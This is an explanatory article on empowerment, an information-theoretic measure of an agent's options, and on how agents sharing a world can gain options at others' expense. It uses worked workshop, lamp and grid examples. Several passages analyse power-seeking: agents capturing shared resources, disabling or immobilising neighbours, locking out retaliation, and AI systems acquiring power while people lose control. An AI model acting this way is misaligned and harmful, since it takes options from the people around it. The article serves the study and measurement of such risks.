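# Measuring the power of agents who share a world: empowerment, its multi-agent forms, and gains made at others' expense

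## Measuring what an agent could do

Empowerment measures how much an agent could do from its current situation, whatever its goals. An agent is anything that acts and perceives some result of acting, such as a bacterium, a person, a robot or a program that browses the web. Empowerment is measured in bits and grows roughly with the number of different futures that the agent's actions can select among. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *Empowerment* in 2005 as a general-purpose guide for animals and robots without a particular task. Researchers have since developed a family of related measures, and many now want to measure how much power an AI system has and how much people keep when they live alongside such systems. When agents share a world, one agent can gain options by creating new ones or by taking another's, and its empowerment may be the same either way.

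### Why leave the goals out

An agent's position can be judged by how likely the agent is to get what it wants, but Klyubin and colleagues objected that someone must then design and tune a new utility function, a score for each situation, for every new system and task. They also argued that evolution provides feedback mainly through death, which is little help to an animal deciding where to go next, and guessed that something more local and immediate helps it along. They considered the sugar concentration around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group, and the money in a person's bank account. Each of these seemingly unrelated quantities gives an agent more options: sugar keeps the bacterium alive long enough to reach more places, rank gives the chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money can be exchanged for almost anything. Players of the board game Othello had similarly begun to count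 "mobility", the number of moves open to a player, and to prefer positions with more of it.

The idea behind empowerment predates the formula. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) connect it with Heinz von Foerster's rule of always acting to increase the number of choices, and with the psychologist Martin Seligman's work on "learned helplessness", which concerns people stuck in situations where their actions seem to make no difference. The idea also fits everyday preferences. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) observe in *Empowerment*, most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open. Salge and colleagues concede that the work so far does not conclusively show that evolution pushes organisms towards empowerment, but the measure does not depend on that hypothesis.

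Often nobody knows what goals an AI system has. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) points out that the usual benchmarks test an agent against a few objectives that people have written down, so they can miss an agent that is pursuing something else. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives two more reasons to measure power. Optimal agents tend to acquire power under a wide range of objectives, so anyone watching for this needs a way to recognise it. People may also lose control to AI systems through many small, unremarkable transfers of power, which only continuous measurement would catch. But a measure that ignores goals counts valuable and worthless options equally, so some researchers prefer measures that start from goals.

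### States, actions and bits

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes a toy taxi that illustrates most of the terms the definition needs. The taxi drives on a grid of five by five cells, with four marked stops and one passenger. A *state* is a full description of this world at one moment: the taxi's cell, the passenger's location (one of the stops, or in the car) and the passenger's destination. That gives 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. There are six *actions*: four moves, picking up and dropping off. The *transition probabilities* give, for each state and action, the chance of each possible next state. They account for the randomness in the taxi's movement, since each move has a 20% chance of going in a random direction. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which assigns a probability to each action in each state.

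The rest comes from information theory. *Entropy* measures uncertainty. If outcome x has probability p(x), the entropy is H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and thirty-two have 5. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits because the result is easy to guess.

*Mutual information* is the amount of uncertainty about one thing that disappears on learning another. For an action A and the state S′ that follows it,

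I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A),

where H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty about the result that remains, on average, for someone who knows the action. Take a lamp with a two-way switch, and a person who sets the switch by tossing a coin. With sound wiring, the lamp's state is uncertain beforehand (1 bit) and certain for anyone who can see the switch (0 bits), so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the wire has come loose and the lamp flickers at random, the switch tells an onlooker nothing: 1 − 1 = 0. If the lamp does the opposite of what the switch should make it do one time in ten, the figure is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization*, reads the two terms as variety of outcomes and control over them. The flickering lamp has plenty of variety, and nobody controls it.

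Now suppose the person never touches the switch. The lamp stays off, so H(S′) and the mutual information are both zero, even though the wiring is perfect. The mutual information is zero because of the person's habits, so to measure what the switch allows, we have to find the way of choosing actions that maximizes it. That maximum is the *channel capacity*, which in Claude Shannon's theory of communication is the largest number of bits that a sender can reliably get through a line.

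### The definition

Klyubin and colleagues treated the world itself as the line. The action is the message that goes in, and what the agent later perceives is the message that comes out. The empowerment of a state s is the capacity of that channel:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′), starting from s.

Here p(a) is a probability distribution over the actions, and the maximum is over all such distributions. In a noisy world, the maximum usually has no closed form, but the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard iterative procedure, finds it.

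Without noise, the formula reduces to counting distinguishable results, as Salge and colleagues explain. If each action leads to exactly one result, then anyone who knows the action knows the result, so H(S′ | A) = 0 and only H(S′) remains to maximise. Entropy is greatest when all the possible results are equally likely, and the agent can always arrange that by a suitable choice of p(a). With k distinguishable results, the maximum is therefore log₂ k. If there are four actions and two of them do the same thing, the agent gives each of the other two a probability of one third and splits the last third between the duplicates, which gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A hundred actions with a single perceived result give log₂ 1 = 0. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's companion paper of the same year, uses this example to explain why counting actions is not enough.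 For noisy worlds, Jung and colleagues describe empowerment as the logarithm of the *effective* number of successor states. The unreliable lamp switch, at 0.53 bits, has about 1.4 effective successor states.

The same actions can give an agent more empowerment in one state than in another. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* (Chen and Prokopenko, 2025) treats an atom in a magnet as an agent that can flip its spin or leave it, and that senses only the energy of its links with its four neighbours. If more neighbours point one way than the other, a flip reverses the sign of that energy, and the atom has 1 bit of empowerment. If two point up and two point down, the energy is zero with or without the flip, and the atom has 0 bits.

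Whether two outcomes are distinguishable depends on the observer, which in the original definition is the agent. Turning a page with the left hand or the right counts as two outcomes if the agent perceives its hands, but as one if it perceives only the page. Klyubin and colleagues put an agent on a grid with a box that it could push. When the agent sensed only its own position, its five-step empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, as though there were no box. When it also sensed the box's position, its empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, though the physics was the same in both cases. Many later authors instead compute empowerment over states of the world, which amounts to assuming that the agent sees everything.

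Empowerment measures what an agent could do, so it doesn't depend on the agent's policy. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes this as removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that is its body. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) treats empowerment as a property of the environment's structure. The maximising p(a) is used only to score the state, and an agent that seeks empowerment heads for states with high scores without drawing its actions from that distribution. *Effective empowerment* drops the maximum and takes the mutual information under the policy the agent actually follows. Song and colleagues use this form for language-model agents, averaging it over the states the agent visits. An agent stuck in a loop has low effective empowerment even when its environment offers many options.

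### How far ahead to look

A single action often has little effect, so most work looks at the result of a sequence of n actions, where n is called the *horizon*. On an endless grid where an agent can move to any of four neighbouring cells or stay put, Klyubin and colleagues found an n-step empowerment of log₂(2n² + 2n + 1), the logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach. It can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five. There are 3,125 sequences of five actions, and nearly all of them end in the same cell as some other sequence.

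How a cell ranks depends on the horizon. In a maze of ten by ten cells, the one-step values ran from 1 to 2.32 bits, or from two reachable cells to five. At one step, a cell in a cramped room scores the same as one in an open field if the walls are just out of reach. At ten steps, the values ran from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, or from about 23 cells to 85, and the central parts of the maze stood out. A much longer horizon would remove these differences, because once the agent can get from any cell to any other within the horizon, every cell scores log₂ 100. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". No value of n is right in general, and an opening or a trap that lies beyond the horizon does not affect the score.

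The original version of empowerment is *open-loop*, meaning that the agent commits to its whole sequence of actions beforehand. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a *closed-loop* version, in which each action can depend on what has happened so far. The closed-loop value is never lower than the open-loop value, and the two are usually equal in a world without noise or surprises.

In the taxi world, Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment and found that it rose around a stop where a passenger was waiting, and around the destination once the passenger was in the car. A designer would have marked these places as subgoals, but the computation was not given delivery as a goal. The test is easy, since moving the passenger is almost the only thing worth doing in that world, but it shows that empowerment can identify places where new possibilities open up.

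### Two people in one workshop

These examples all have one agent. Now suppose that two joiners, A and B, share a workshop (A no longer stands for the action in the formula). Each has a bench and a few electric tools, and all the tools run off one circuit. The horizon is one working day, in which each joiner can make a stool, a shelf or a box, or leave the bench bare. Each joiner's outcome is what stands on their own bench at the end of the day, and nothing goes wrong by chance. So each has 4 possible outcomes, or 2 bits.

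Then A buys a machine that can make 31 different pieces. Counting the empty bench, A now has 32 possible outcomes, or 5 bits. The effect on B depends on where the machine gets its electricity.

If A runs the machine from a separate generator, B's tools work as before and B keeps all 4 outcomes. This is a *harmless expansion*, in which one agent's options grow and everyone else's stay the same. If the machine takes all the power from the shared circuit, B's tools stop working. B can still pick up each tool and pull its trigger, so B has lost no actions, but the bench will be empty in the evening whatever B does, which leaves 1 outcome, or 0 bits. This is a *capture*, a gain in one agent's options that reduces another's. In a *partial capture*, the machine leaves enough current for one small saw, so B can make a box or nothing, which gives 2 outcomes, or 1 bit.

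| Case | A's outcomes | A's empowerment | B's outcomes | B's empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | 4 | 2 bits | 4 | 2 bits |
| Harmless expansion | 32 | 5 bits | 4 | 2 bits |
| Partial capture | 32 | 5 bits | 2 | 1 bit |
| Capture | 32 | 5 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

B's figures assume that A keeps the machine running all day, and deciding what to assume about other people's behaviour is a separate problem. The figures also depend on the horizon. If B's tools had batteries that would last one more day, a one-day measurement would give B 2 bits in every row, and the loss would appear only over a longer horizon.

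A's figure needs no such care, because it does not depend on B. Klyubin and colleagues deliberately defined what an agent does solely by what that agent perceives, and held that what other agents perceive of its actions does not matter. This definition is convenient for a bacterium looking for sugar, since it requires no outside view of the world, but it works less well in a shared workshop. Salge and colleagues noted that in some shared environments one agent can raise its empowerment only to the detriment of another, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) starts from the point that the single-agent formulation does not extend directly to several interacting agents. With the machine running, A scores 5 bits whether B is working or standing idle at a dead bench, so a measure would have to include more than A's figure to tell all three cases apart.

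## Empowerment of one agent in a world with others

The calculation of A's 5 bits in the workshop could ignore B because nothing B did could change what was on A's bench. Neighbours usually do interfere with each other. The next state then depends on both A's action a and B's action b, but the channel that defines empowerment has only one input, so anyone computing A's empowerment must first decide how to treat b.

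### Putting B into A's channel

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who measure the empowerment of a human working beside a robot, average the other agent out. If B takes action b in state s with probability π_B(b | s), then A's channel is

p(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_B(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b),

where P gives the chance of each next state once both actions are known. A's empowerment is the capacity of this averaged channel. The formula works for any policy of B's, so the difficulty lies in choosing one. We can hold B fixed at a single known action, treat B as random, use the predictions of some model of B, or assume that B is hostile and pick the policy that leaves A with the least capacity.

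*New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) describes computer-game opponents that try to raise their own empowerment and lower the player's. These opponents treat all the player's moves as equally likely, so on a platform surrounded by lava, they expect the player to step into the lava as readily as to stay out of it. Guckelsberger and colleagues consider this a weakness, but they think it would be short-sighted to assume a hostile player instead, because a human player trying to get somewhere would probably rather avoid an opponent than fight it. They suggest modelling the player as also seeking empowerment.

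Shah and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, make two different assumptions in one procedure. When they compute an agent's empowerment, the other agents' actions count as noise in its channel. When the agent then picks its next move, it supposes that everyone else's action is zero. With one number for each agent's action and one for what A senses, their formula becomes

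E = ½ log₂(1 + f²P / (σ² + g²Q)).

P is the power of A's actions, and f is how strongly they affect what A senses. Q is the power of B's actions, and g is how strongly they affect what A senses. σ² is the variance of the noise in A's sensor. If f, g and σ² all equal 1 and P is 15, A's empowerment is 2 bits when B keeps still (Q = 0) and 1 bit when B acts with a power of 4 (Q = 4).

### A lamp with two switches

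In a smaller example, a workshop lamp has two switches, one at each bench, and is on when exactly one of them is up, like the light on many staircases. If 1 stands for "up" and "on" and 0 for "down" and "off", the lamp's state is a XOR b, where a and b are the switch positions, so moving either switch always changes the lamp's state.

Let q be the probability that B puts the switch up. Whatever A does, the lamp ends in one state with probability q and in the other with probability 1 − q. The uncertainty that remains for someone who knows A's action is therefore

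h₂(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q),

and A can do nothing to reduce it. The most A can do is to make the lamp's state as varied as possible, by putting the switch up half the time, which gives the lamp 1 bit of entropy. So A's empowerment is 1 − h₂(q).

| What B does | What A sees before acting | A's empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Always leaves the switch down | Nothing | 1 bit |
| Puts it up one time in ten | Nothing | 0.53 bits |
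| Tosses a coin | Nothing | 0 bits |
| Tosses a coin | B's switch | 1 bit |

A hostile B would also reduce A's empowerment to 0 bits, since tossing a coin to choose its actions is the policy that lowers A's empowerment most. B only needs to be unpredictable to do this, even if it is no stronger than A.

The last row differs because the position of B's switch is now part of the state that A knows, and in either position A can turn the lamp on or off. Salge and colleagues give the general rule, which they credit to Philippe Capdepuy, that an agent with partial knowledge of the state of the world has at least as much empowerment as one with no knowledge of it and at most as much as one that knows it exactly. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* proves that one bit of information lets a controller remove at most one more bit of uncertainty from the outcome than it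 could without it. The lamp example reaches this limit, because someone who wants the lamp off can do nothing about B's coin without seeing B's switch, but can guarantee darkness after one look at it.

### What A gains when B stands still

Suppose B tosses a coin every evening. If A tapes B's switch down, A's empowerment rises from 0 bits to 1. The lamp still has two states and A still has one switch, but A no longer faces the uncertainty about B that kept its empowerment at zero. So an agent that seeks empowerment has a reason to make its neighbours predictable, and tying them down is one way to do it. The formula with P and Q gives A a similar reason to restrict B, since A's empowerment rises if A gets a stronger motor or B gets a weaker one.

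This differs from taking a resource. When A's machine took the shared current, A used up something that B needed, and the current gave A 28 outcomes that A hadn't had before. A generator would have given A the same gain at no cost to B. With the lamp, there is nothing to supply more of, because A's problem is ignorance. A window onto B's bench would solve it just as well as the tape, and B's switch would still work. (If A then used the window to cancel every move of B's, B would lose all influence over the lamp anyway, so the window is harmless only if A leaves some of B's choices alone.)

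B's own empowerment can fail to reflect the damage that the tape does because, by the same formula, it depends on what A does. If A was also tossing a coin before the tape went on, B had 0 bits then and has 0 bits now. Comparing the two agents' empowerment before and after would show a gain of 1 bit for A and no loss for B, which looks harmless, although B's switch no longer does anything. If A had been leaving the other switch alone, the same tape would have taken B from 1 bit to 0.

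Orderly neighbours increase empowerment in magnets as well as lamps. Chen and Prokopenko varied how strongly the atoms in their magnet pull each other into line, and average empowerment was highest under strong coupling, when almost every atom points the same way. With no coupling, an atom's four neighbours are evenly split in 6 of their 16 possible arrangements. The atom has 0 bits of empowerment in those arrangements and 1 bit in the others, so the average is 0.625 bits. In an aligned magnet the even splits disappear, and the average approaches 1 bit.

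The game opponents of Guckelsberger and colleagues immobilised the player. On the platform in the lava, an opponent that could only walk went up to the player and blocked the way. An opponent that could also push shoved the player into the lava and then blocked every route back. When the platform had a healing tile in the middle, an injured opponent captured the tile, pushing the player off if necessary. But this is weak evidence about self-interest, because the opponents were designed to lower the player's empowerment as well as raise their own, with equal weight on both. An experiment in which an AI assistant can freeze a bystander provides more direct evidence.

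### What an agent could do and what it does

Capacity is a maximum over everything A might do, with B's policy held fixed at π_B. If B has never touched the switch, A scores 1 bit. That score depends partly on B's restraint, because B could reduce it to zero on any evening by tossing a coin to decide whether to flip the switch.

Effective empowerment uses A's actual behaviour too. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "on-policy empowerment" and treats it as a lower bound on the capacity. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) calls the maximum "potential empowerment". It computes effective empowerment from a set of skills that the agent picks from with equal probability, so the result still depends on which skills the agent has learned.

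An agent's effective empowerment can be far below its capacity. Suppose an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one outcome and one leads to another. If it picks actions uniformly, its effective empowerment is about 0.08 bits, although its capacity is 1 bit. The difference is more extreme for atoms in a strongly coupled magnet. Each has a capacity of nearly 1 bit, but hardly any atom ever flips, so their effective empowerment is close to zero.

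This choice affects whether a capture counts as a loss. Suppose B makes a stool every day and never makes anything else. B's effective empowerment is 0 bits both before and after A's machine takes the current, but B's capacity falls from 2 bits to 0. If we measured B's power by its habits, A could take away any option B wasn't using and the measure would show no loss. Effective empowerment is more useful for measuring how much an agent has actually steered events, which capacity doesn't show.

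### Fixed plans and plans that respond

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) sets the original open-loop definition beside Capdepuy's closed-loop version, which replaces mutual information with *directed information*. In the form that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use, this is

Σ_t I(a₁…a_t ; s_t | s₀…s_{t−1}).

At each step, the sum adds the information that A's actions so far provide about the new state, given all the earlier states. Salge and colleagues expected the difference between the two versions to be small in most settings, but it can be large when the surprises come from another agent.

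Suppose B tosses a coin once, sets its switch by the result and then leaves it alone, while A gets two turns. If A must fix both actions in advance, the lamp's final state is a₂ XOR b, which is equally likely to be on or off whatever A planned, so A has 0 bits. If A can respond, A leaves its own switch down on the first turn and looks at the lamp, which reveals b. A can then set the lamp at will on the second turn, and so has 1 bit. The tape therefore adds 1 bit to A's empowerment on the open-loop measure and nothing on the closed-loop one. Watching the lamp helps A only because B's switch stays put afterwards. If B tosses a new coin after A's last turn, A has 0 bits on both measures.

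*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) describes a grid world where open-loop and closed-loop empowerment favour different places. An agent near the centre risks being sent back to the start. If it follows a fixed sequence of moves, that risk grows with the length of the sequence, and open-loop empowerment soon becomes lower at the centre than in a corridor in the corner. If the agent can observe its position and adjust its moves, empowerment at the centre grows with the square of the number of steps, and the agent prefers to stay there. Gregor and colleagues conclude that nobody should use open-loop policies, even just to measure empowerment. Their world had no second agent, but an erratic neighbour poses the same kind of hazard. An agent that measures its empowerment open-loop would have reason to avoid or disable neighbours that it could have coped with by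 paying attention.

### What A's sensor registers

If Chen and Prokopenko's atom sensed its own spin instead of the energy of its links, flipping and not flipping would always give different sensor readings. Its empowerment would then be 1 bit, however disordered its neighbours were. So the advantage of orderly neighbours comes partly from the physics and partly from the choice of sensor.

An agent's empowerment score can also include its power over another agent, depending on what it senses. Suppose A runs the machine from a generator and also has a key to B's fuse box, and B will make a stool if the electricity is on. If A senses only its own bench, there are 32 outcomes, or 5 bits, and the key adds nothing. If A also senses B's bench, each outcome can occur with or without a stool there, which makes 64 outcomes, or 6 bits. The extra bit is A's ability to stop B from working. Guckelsberger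 and colleagues gave their game characters sensors that don't overlap, to keep a character's own empowerment separate from its influence on the other character.

The original definition also covers only the last moment of the horizon. Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), object that this can misjudge an agent's control over its future. They compare two small worlds. In one, an agent can choose an intermediate state and a final state independently. In the other it can't, and the usual measure doesn't capture the difference. They suggest measuring the channel from actions to whole trajectories instead, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do this. In B's case, the original measure counts only what stands on the bench on Friday evening, while the trajectory measure counts every day's work that week. If A cuts the power from Monday to Thursday and restores it on Friday,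 only the trajectory measure will show it.

### Would a longer horizon make A considerate?

Someone might object that this assumes A is short-sighted. People who are harmed retaliate or stop helping, so an agent that looked far enough ahead would leave others' options alone out of self-interest.

A short horizon hides slow losses. Guckelsberger and colleagues mostly looked three steps ahead, and a game character can lose health for some time before it loses any abilities. They therefore made each action succeed with a probability equal to the character's remaining share of health, so a character with 2 of 4 health points fails half the time. They note that a long enough horizon would make this adjustment unnecessary.

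Retaliation can be worked out in the workshop. A has 5 bits with the machine running off the shared circuit, and 2 bits with the machine switched off. On a one-day horizon, A runs it. Now suppose that B, whose tools are dead, tries to pull the main fuse overnight and succeeds with probability r. We count what stands on A's bench at the end of the second day, and assume that A can tell a blackout from a bench left bare on purpose. With probability r, the result is a blackout whatever A tries to make, so A's empowerment is

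(1 − r) × 5 bits.

Switching the machine off is better for A only when this is less than 2 bits, which means that r must be greater than 0.6. If B pulls the fuse four nights in five, B is safe, because taking the current would leave A with only 1 bit. If B manages to pull it only one night in five, A still has 4 bits and keeps the machine running. A longer horizon doesn't protect this weaker B, because A could spend the first day putting a lock on the fuse box. The lock is useful to A only on the longer horizon, since on a one-day horizon A has no reason to worry about B.

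B is also partly protected if A needs B. If the machine's blades have to be sharpened every night and B owns the only electric grinder, A will leave enough current for the grinder, but has no reason to leave enough for stools and shelves. A also wants the sharpening done reliably, which is one more reason to make B predictable. One of the game opponents, which could both push and heal the player, behaved much like this. It pushed the player into the lava, then healed the player enough to survive but not enough to get back to the platform. It kept the player alive for the sake of its own empowerment, and when Guckelsberger and colleagues gave that empowerment less weight, it let the player die.

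A very long horizon can give every state the same score, as it would in the maze, and then A has no reason to prefer a state in which B is free. Turner and colleagues also object that the choice of horizon is arbitrary and ignores how much the agent discounts the future. To make A considerate in this way, a designer would have to find a horizon long enough to include B's revenge but too short for A to prevent it.

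Shah and colleagues provide some evidence on how much strength matters. They joined the tips of two pendulums with an elastic tendon and gave each pendulum a motor at its own hinge and a sensor for its own angle. Each pendulum acted to maximise its own empowerment. When one motor was much stronger, that pendulum tended to swing upright and stay there, and the tendon held the weaker one back. When the motors were about equally strong, both pendulums could end up upright together. Each generally had less empowerment there than a dominant pendulum had in a very unequal pair, so each would still have gained from a large advantage in strength, even though the outcome looks like respect between equals. The experiment tests strength better than foresight, since the horizon was 1.3 seconds and each pendulum chose its moves as though the other's motor were off.

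## Several agents seeking empowerment at once

In the examples so far, B followed a fixed policy while A tried to raise its own empowerment. If B seeks empowerment too, each agent's best choice depends on what the other does. Multi-user information theory, which studies several senders that share a medium, has two models for this. In a *multiple-access channel*, all the senders affect one outcome, as when two people have switches for the same lamp. In an *interference channel*, each sender has its own outcome, as when two carpenters work at separate benches, and the other senders' actions add noise to it.

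### One outcome for two agents

Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (2012), treat two agents in one environment as a multiple-access channel. Let X₁ be A's action, X₂ B's action and Y the state that results. If R₁ and R₂ are the numbers of bits per round that A and B get through to Y, then

R₁ ≤ I(X₁; Y | X₂)

R₂ ≤ I(X₂; Y | X₁)

R₁ + R₂ ≤ I(X₁, X₂; Y).

The first bound is the information that Y gives about A's action when B's action is already known, and the second is the same with the agents swapped. The third applies because both messages must pass through the same Y.

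The lamp with two switches is on when exactly one switch is up. Anyone who knows the position of B's switch can work out A's from the lamp, so A's rate can be as high as 1 bit. The same is true of B's. But a lamp with two states can't carry more than 1 bit in total, so the agents have to divide that bit between them (R₁ + R₂ ≤ 1).

The two agents divide the available influence badly if they act independently. Each agent's switching is noise to the other, so each has to limit its switching to leave the other any influence. If both put their switches up about one time in eight, each gets about 0.21 bits, which is the most an equal split can give them when they act independently. If they take turns, with one leaving its switch alone each day, each has 1 bit on its own days and 0.5 bits on average. Taking turns requires a calendar or some other information that both agents have before they act.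 Capdepuy and colleagues show that such a common source lets agents reach divisions they could not otherwise reach. It does not increase the total that the two can add beyond what the source already contains.

A pair of agents can also gain control that neither has separately. The *joint capacity* is the maximum of I(X₁, X₂; Y) when a single controller chooses both actions. Suppose we rewire the lamp so that it goes on when both switches are up, off when both are down, and on or off at random when they differ. A single controller always sets the switches alike and has 1 bit. Two agents who choose independently have at most 0.5 bits between them, because their switches differ half the time. If B tosses a coin, A alone has 0.19 bits. Capdepuy and colleagues searched about 1.5 million small channels and found none in which coordination more than doubled the capacity, a limit the rewired lamp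 reaches. But if A and B get their 1 bit by both copying a shared signal, the lamp follows the signal and neither agent contributes any choice.

Coordination matters less when agents are less likely to block each other. In an example from the same paper, two agents on a line can each step left, step right or stay put, but they can't occupy the same tile. When they start side by side, they have 2.5 bits of empowerment together if they act independently and 2.58 if they coordinate. When they start with two empty tiles between them, they can't collide in one step, and they have 3.17 bits either way.

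### Neighbours on a grid

Other agents can also be useful, as Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv found in *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (2007). They placed agents on a grid whose edges wrap around. Each agent could stay where it was or step into an empty neighbouring cell. It sensed only how many other agents were nearby in each of four directions, not its own position. The agents moved at random while the researchers measured their one-step empowerment, with numbers ranging from a single agent to an almost full grid.

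Empowerment was low on empty and full grids and highest at some density of agents in between. An agent on an empty grid can go anywhere, but its sensor reads zero wherever it goes, so it can't tell its moves apart. On a full grid it can't move at all. With some neighbours around, it has room to move, and its sensor reading can change when it does. When an agent could take its current reading into account, the density that gave the highest empowerment also depended on the sensor's range.

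This result depends heavily on the choice of sensor. An agent that sensed its own position would have 5 distinguishable outcomes on an empty grid, or 2.32 bits, and each neighbour blocking a cell would remove one outcome. In an earlier experiment with two agents that sensed their own positions, Capdepuy and colleagues found that the agents gained from each other only if they could collide and also knew something about each other's location.

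In the last experiment of the 2007 paper, 1,000 agents stopped moving at random and instead moved towards the sensor readings that had been associated with the most empowerment. Their movement changed the surroundings on which the empowerment values depended, so the values had to be recomputed repeatedly. The agents formed dense clusters, clusters with a ring of agents around them like a membrane, and striped blocks. None of these structures lasted, because a new rule of behaviour eventually emerged each time and broke them up.

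### Selfish and collective maximisation

Agents in these organised-looking clusters do not necessarily have much empowerment. In his doctoral thesis, *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, Capdepuy (2010) repeated the experiment with a different sensor and compared three ways of moving. Agents that moved at random had 0.40 bits of empowerment each, and agents that each pursued their own empowerment had between 0.53 and 0.60. Capdepuy also searched for a single rule that would give the whole crowd the most empowerment, and found one that gave 1.38 bits each and arranged the agents in stripes. He explains the difference by suggesting that selfish agents move close to others to get a more informative view, and in doing so push some of them into places where they can barely move.

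Two puzzles in the thesis show how the outcome depends on the situation. In one, A and B stand outside a bathroom that holds one person. Each has 1 bit of empowerment, since each can go in or stay out. If A goes in, A still has 1 bit, because it can stay or leave, while B has 0 bits until A comes out. So A has a reason to go in even though its score doesn't rise, because B can then no longer take that bit away by going in first.

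In the other puzzle, the agents stand beside a well, and an agent that climbs in can't get out without the other's help. Both do best by staying out, and neither gains by putting the other in. But if B is already in the well, A has 1 bit of empowerment whether or not it pulls B out. Capdepuy notes that this gives A no incentive to help.

In these puzzles only one agent moves at a time. When both act at once, Capdepuy looks for *Nash equilibria*, pairs of policies where neither agent can raise its own empowerment by changing only its own policy. His competitive game has two states, one where A has most of the control over the next state and one where B does. In A's state, the next state is the one A chooses 8 times in 10 if B goes along with the choice, and 7 times in 10 if B interferes. B interferes because this raises the chance of reaching B's own state from 2 in 10 to 3 in 10. A does the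 same in B's state. At the only equilibrium, each agent has about 0.06 bits of empowerment.

The two agents in this game compete over which state comes next, but their total empowerment is not fixed. Both would average more than twice as much if each stopped interfering while the other was in control. Capdepuy's description of the game as close to zero-sum, meaning that one agent's gain is the other's loss, therefore fits only the contest over the next state.

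In his collaborative game, both agents have the most empowerment in the same state. The game has four equilibria. The best gives each agent the maximum possible empowerment and the worst gives each about a third of that, so agents with a common interest can still get stuck in a poor equilibrium. Oddly, much of each agent's empowerment in the good state comes from its ability to spoil things for both, since either agent can end that state with certainty by choosing the wrong action.

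A third game has two climbers on a mountain. A climber near the top has more empowerment because it can climb down to any lower level. A climber trying to go up a level succeeds one time in ten alone, and seven times in ten with help from a partner just above. Capdepuy could not compute the equilibria of this larger game, so he searched for good policies. When each climber's policy improved only its own empowerment, the search cycled among mediocre solutions. When he maximised the sum of the two climbers' empowerment, they usually found a well-coordinated way up.

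| Scenario | Each agent for itself | Best found for all |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd on a grid | 0.53 to 0.60 bits | 1.38 bits |
| Competitive game | 0.06 bits | about 0.15 bits |
| Collaborative game | 0.16 to 0.50 bits | 0.50 bits |
| Mountain | 0.66 or 1.10 bits in typical solutions | 1.55 bits |

In Capdepuy's thesis, the agents coordinated at the best equilibrium of the collaborative game but not at the equilibrium of the competitive one, and he warns that relabelling the actions could reverse either result. These results support a weaker claim than Chen and Prokopenko's, which is that individual agents maximising empowerment coordinate spontaneously because shared information increases what each can do. Capdepuy is also unsure whether the selfish climbers failed because of his search method or because one step is too short a horizon for empowerment to reflect the benefit of helping.

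### Separate outcomes and mutual noise

Capdepuy's games have only a few states and actions, so a computer can go through the possibilities. Bodies that move continuously need another method. Shah and colleagues use the interference channel in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*. The one-number formula in the previous section is the simplest case of their method. The full method has four steps.

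They begin with *linearisation*, which means taking the path the whole system would follow if nobody acted and computing how much a small change in each agent's actions would shift every agent's state at the end of the horizon. Gₙₘ is the effect of agent m's actions on what agent n will sense, so Gₙₙ describes agent n's control over its own future and the other terms describe interference between agents.

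Next comes the *effective noise covariance*. A covariance is a table that records how large some fluctuations are in each direction and how they go together. If Zₙ is the covariance of the noise in agent n's sensor and Sₘ is the covariance of agent m's actions, then the total noise that agent n faces is

Nₙ = Zₙ + Σ_{m≠n} Gₙₘ Sₘ Gₙₘᵀ.

Agent n's empowerment is the largest value of

½ log |Gₙₙ Sₙ Gₙₙᵀ + Nₙ| − ½ log |Nₙ|

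that it can reach by choosing Sₙ within a fixed power budget. (The bars stand for the determinant, which measures the volume over which the fluctuations spread.)

The third step finds these choices by *water-filling*. Each agent divides its power among the directions in which it can act, giving the most to those with the least noise, just as water poured into a vessel with an uneven floor is deepest where the floor is lowest. When one agent changes its allocation, it changes the noise for all the others, so the agents have to take turns adjusting until no agent's choice changes. Shah and colleagues call this *iterative water-filling*.

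For example, two robots stand on one springy platform. Each has 4 units of power to divide between two axes, and each senses its own position with 1 unit of noise per axis. Half of the power that either robot puts into an axis reaches the other's sensor as extra noise on that axis. If A starts with all 4 units on the first axis, B faces noise of 3 on that axis and 1 on the second, so B divides its power 1 and 3. Noise plus power, the water level, is then 4 on both axes. A now faces noise of 1.5 and 2.5 and changes its division to 2.5 and 1.5. B changes to 1.75 and 2.25, and after a few more rounds both robots settle at 2 and 2, each with an empowerment of 1 bit. This is a Nash equilibrium, since neither robot can do better by changing its division alone. Shah and colleagues cite conditions under which the procedure reaches the same equilibrium from any starting point.

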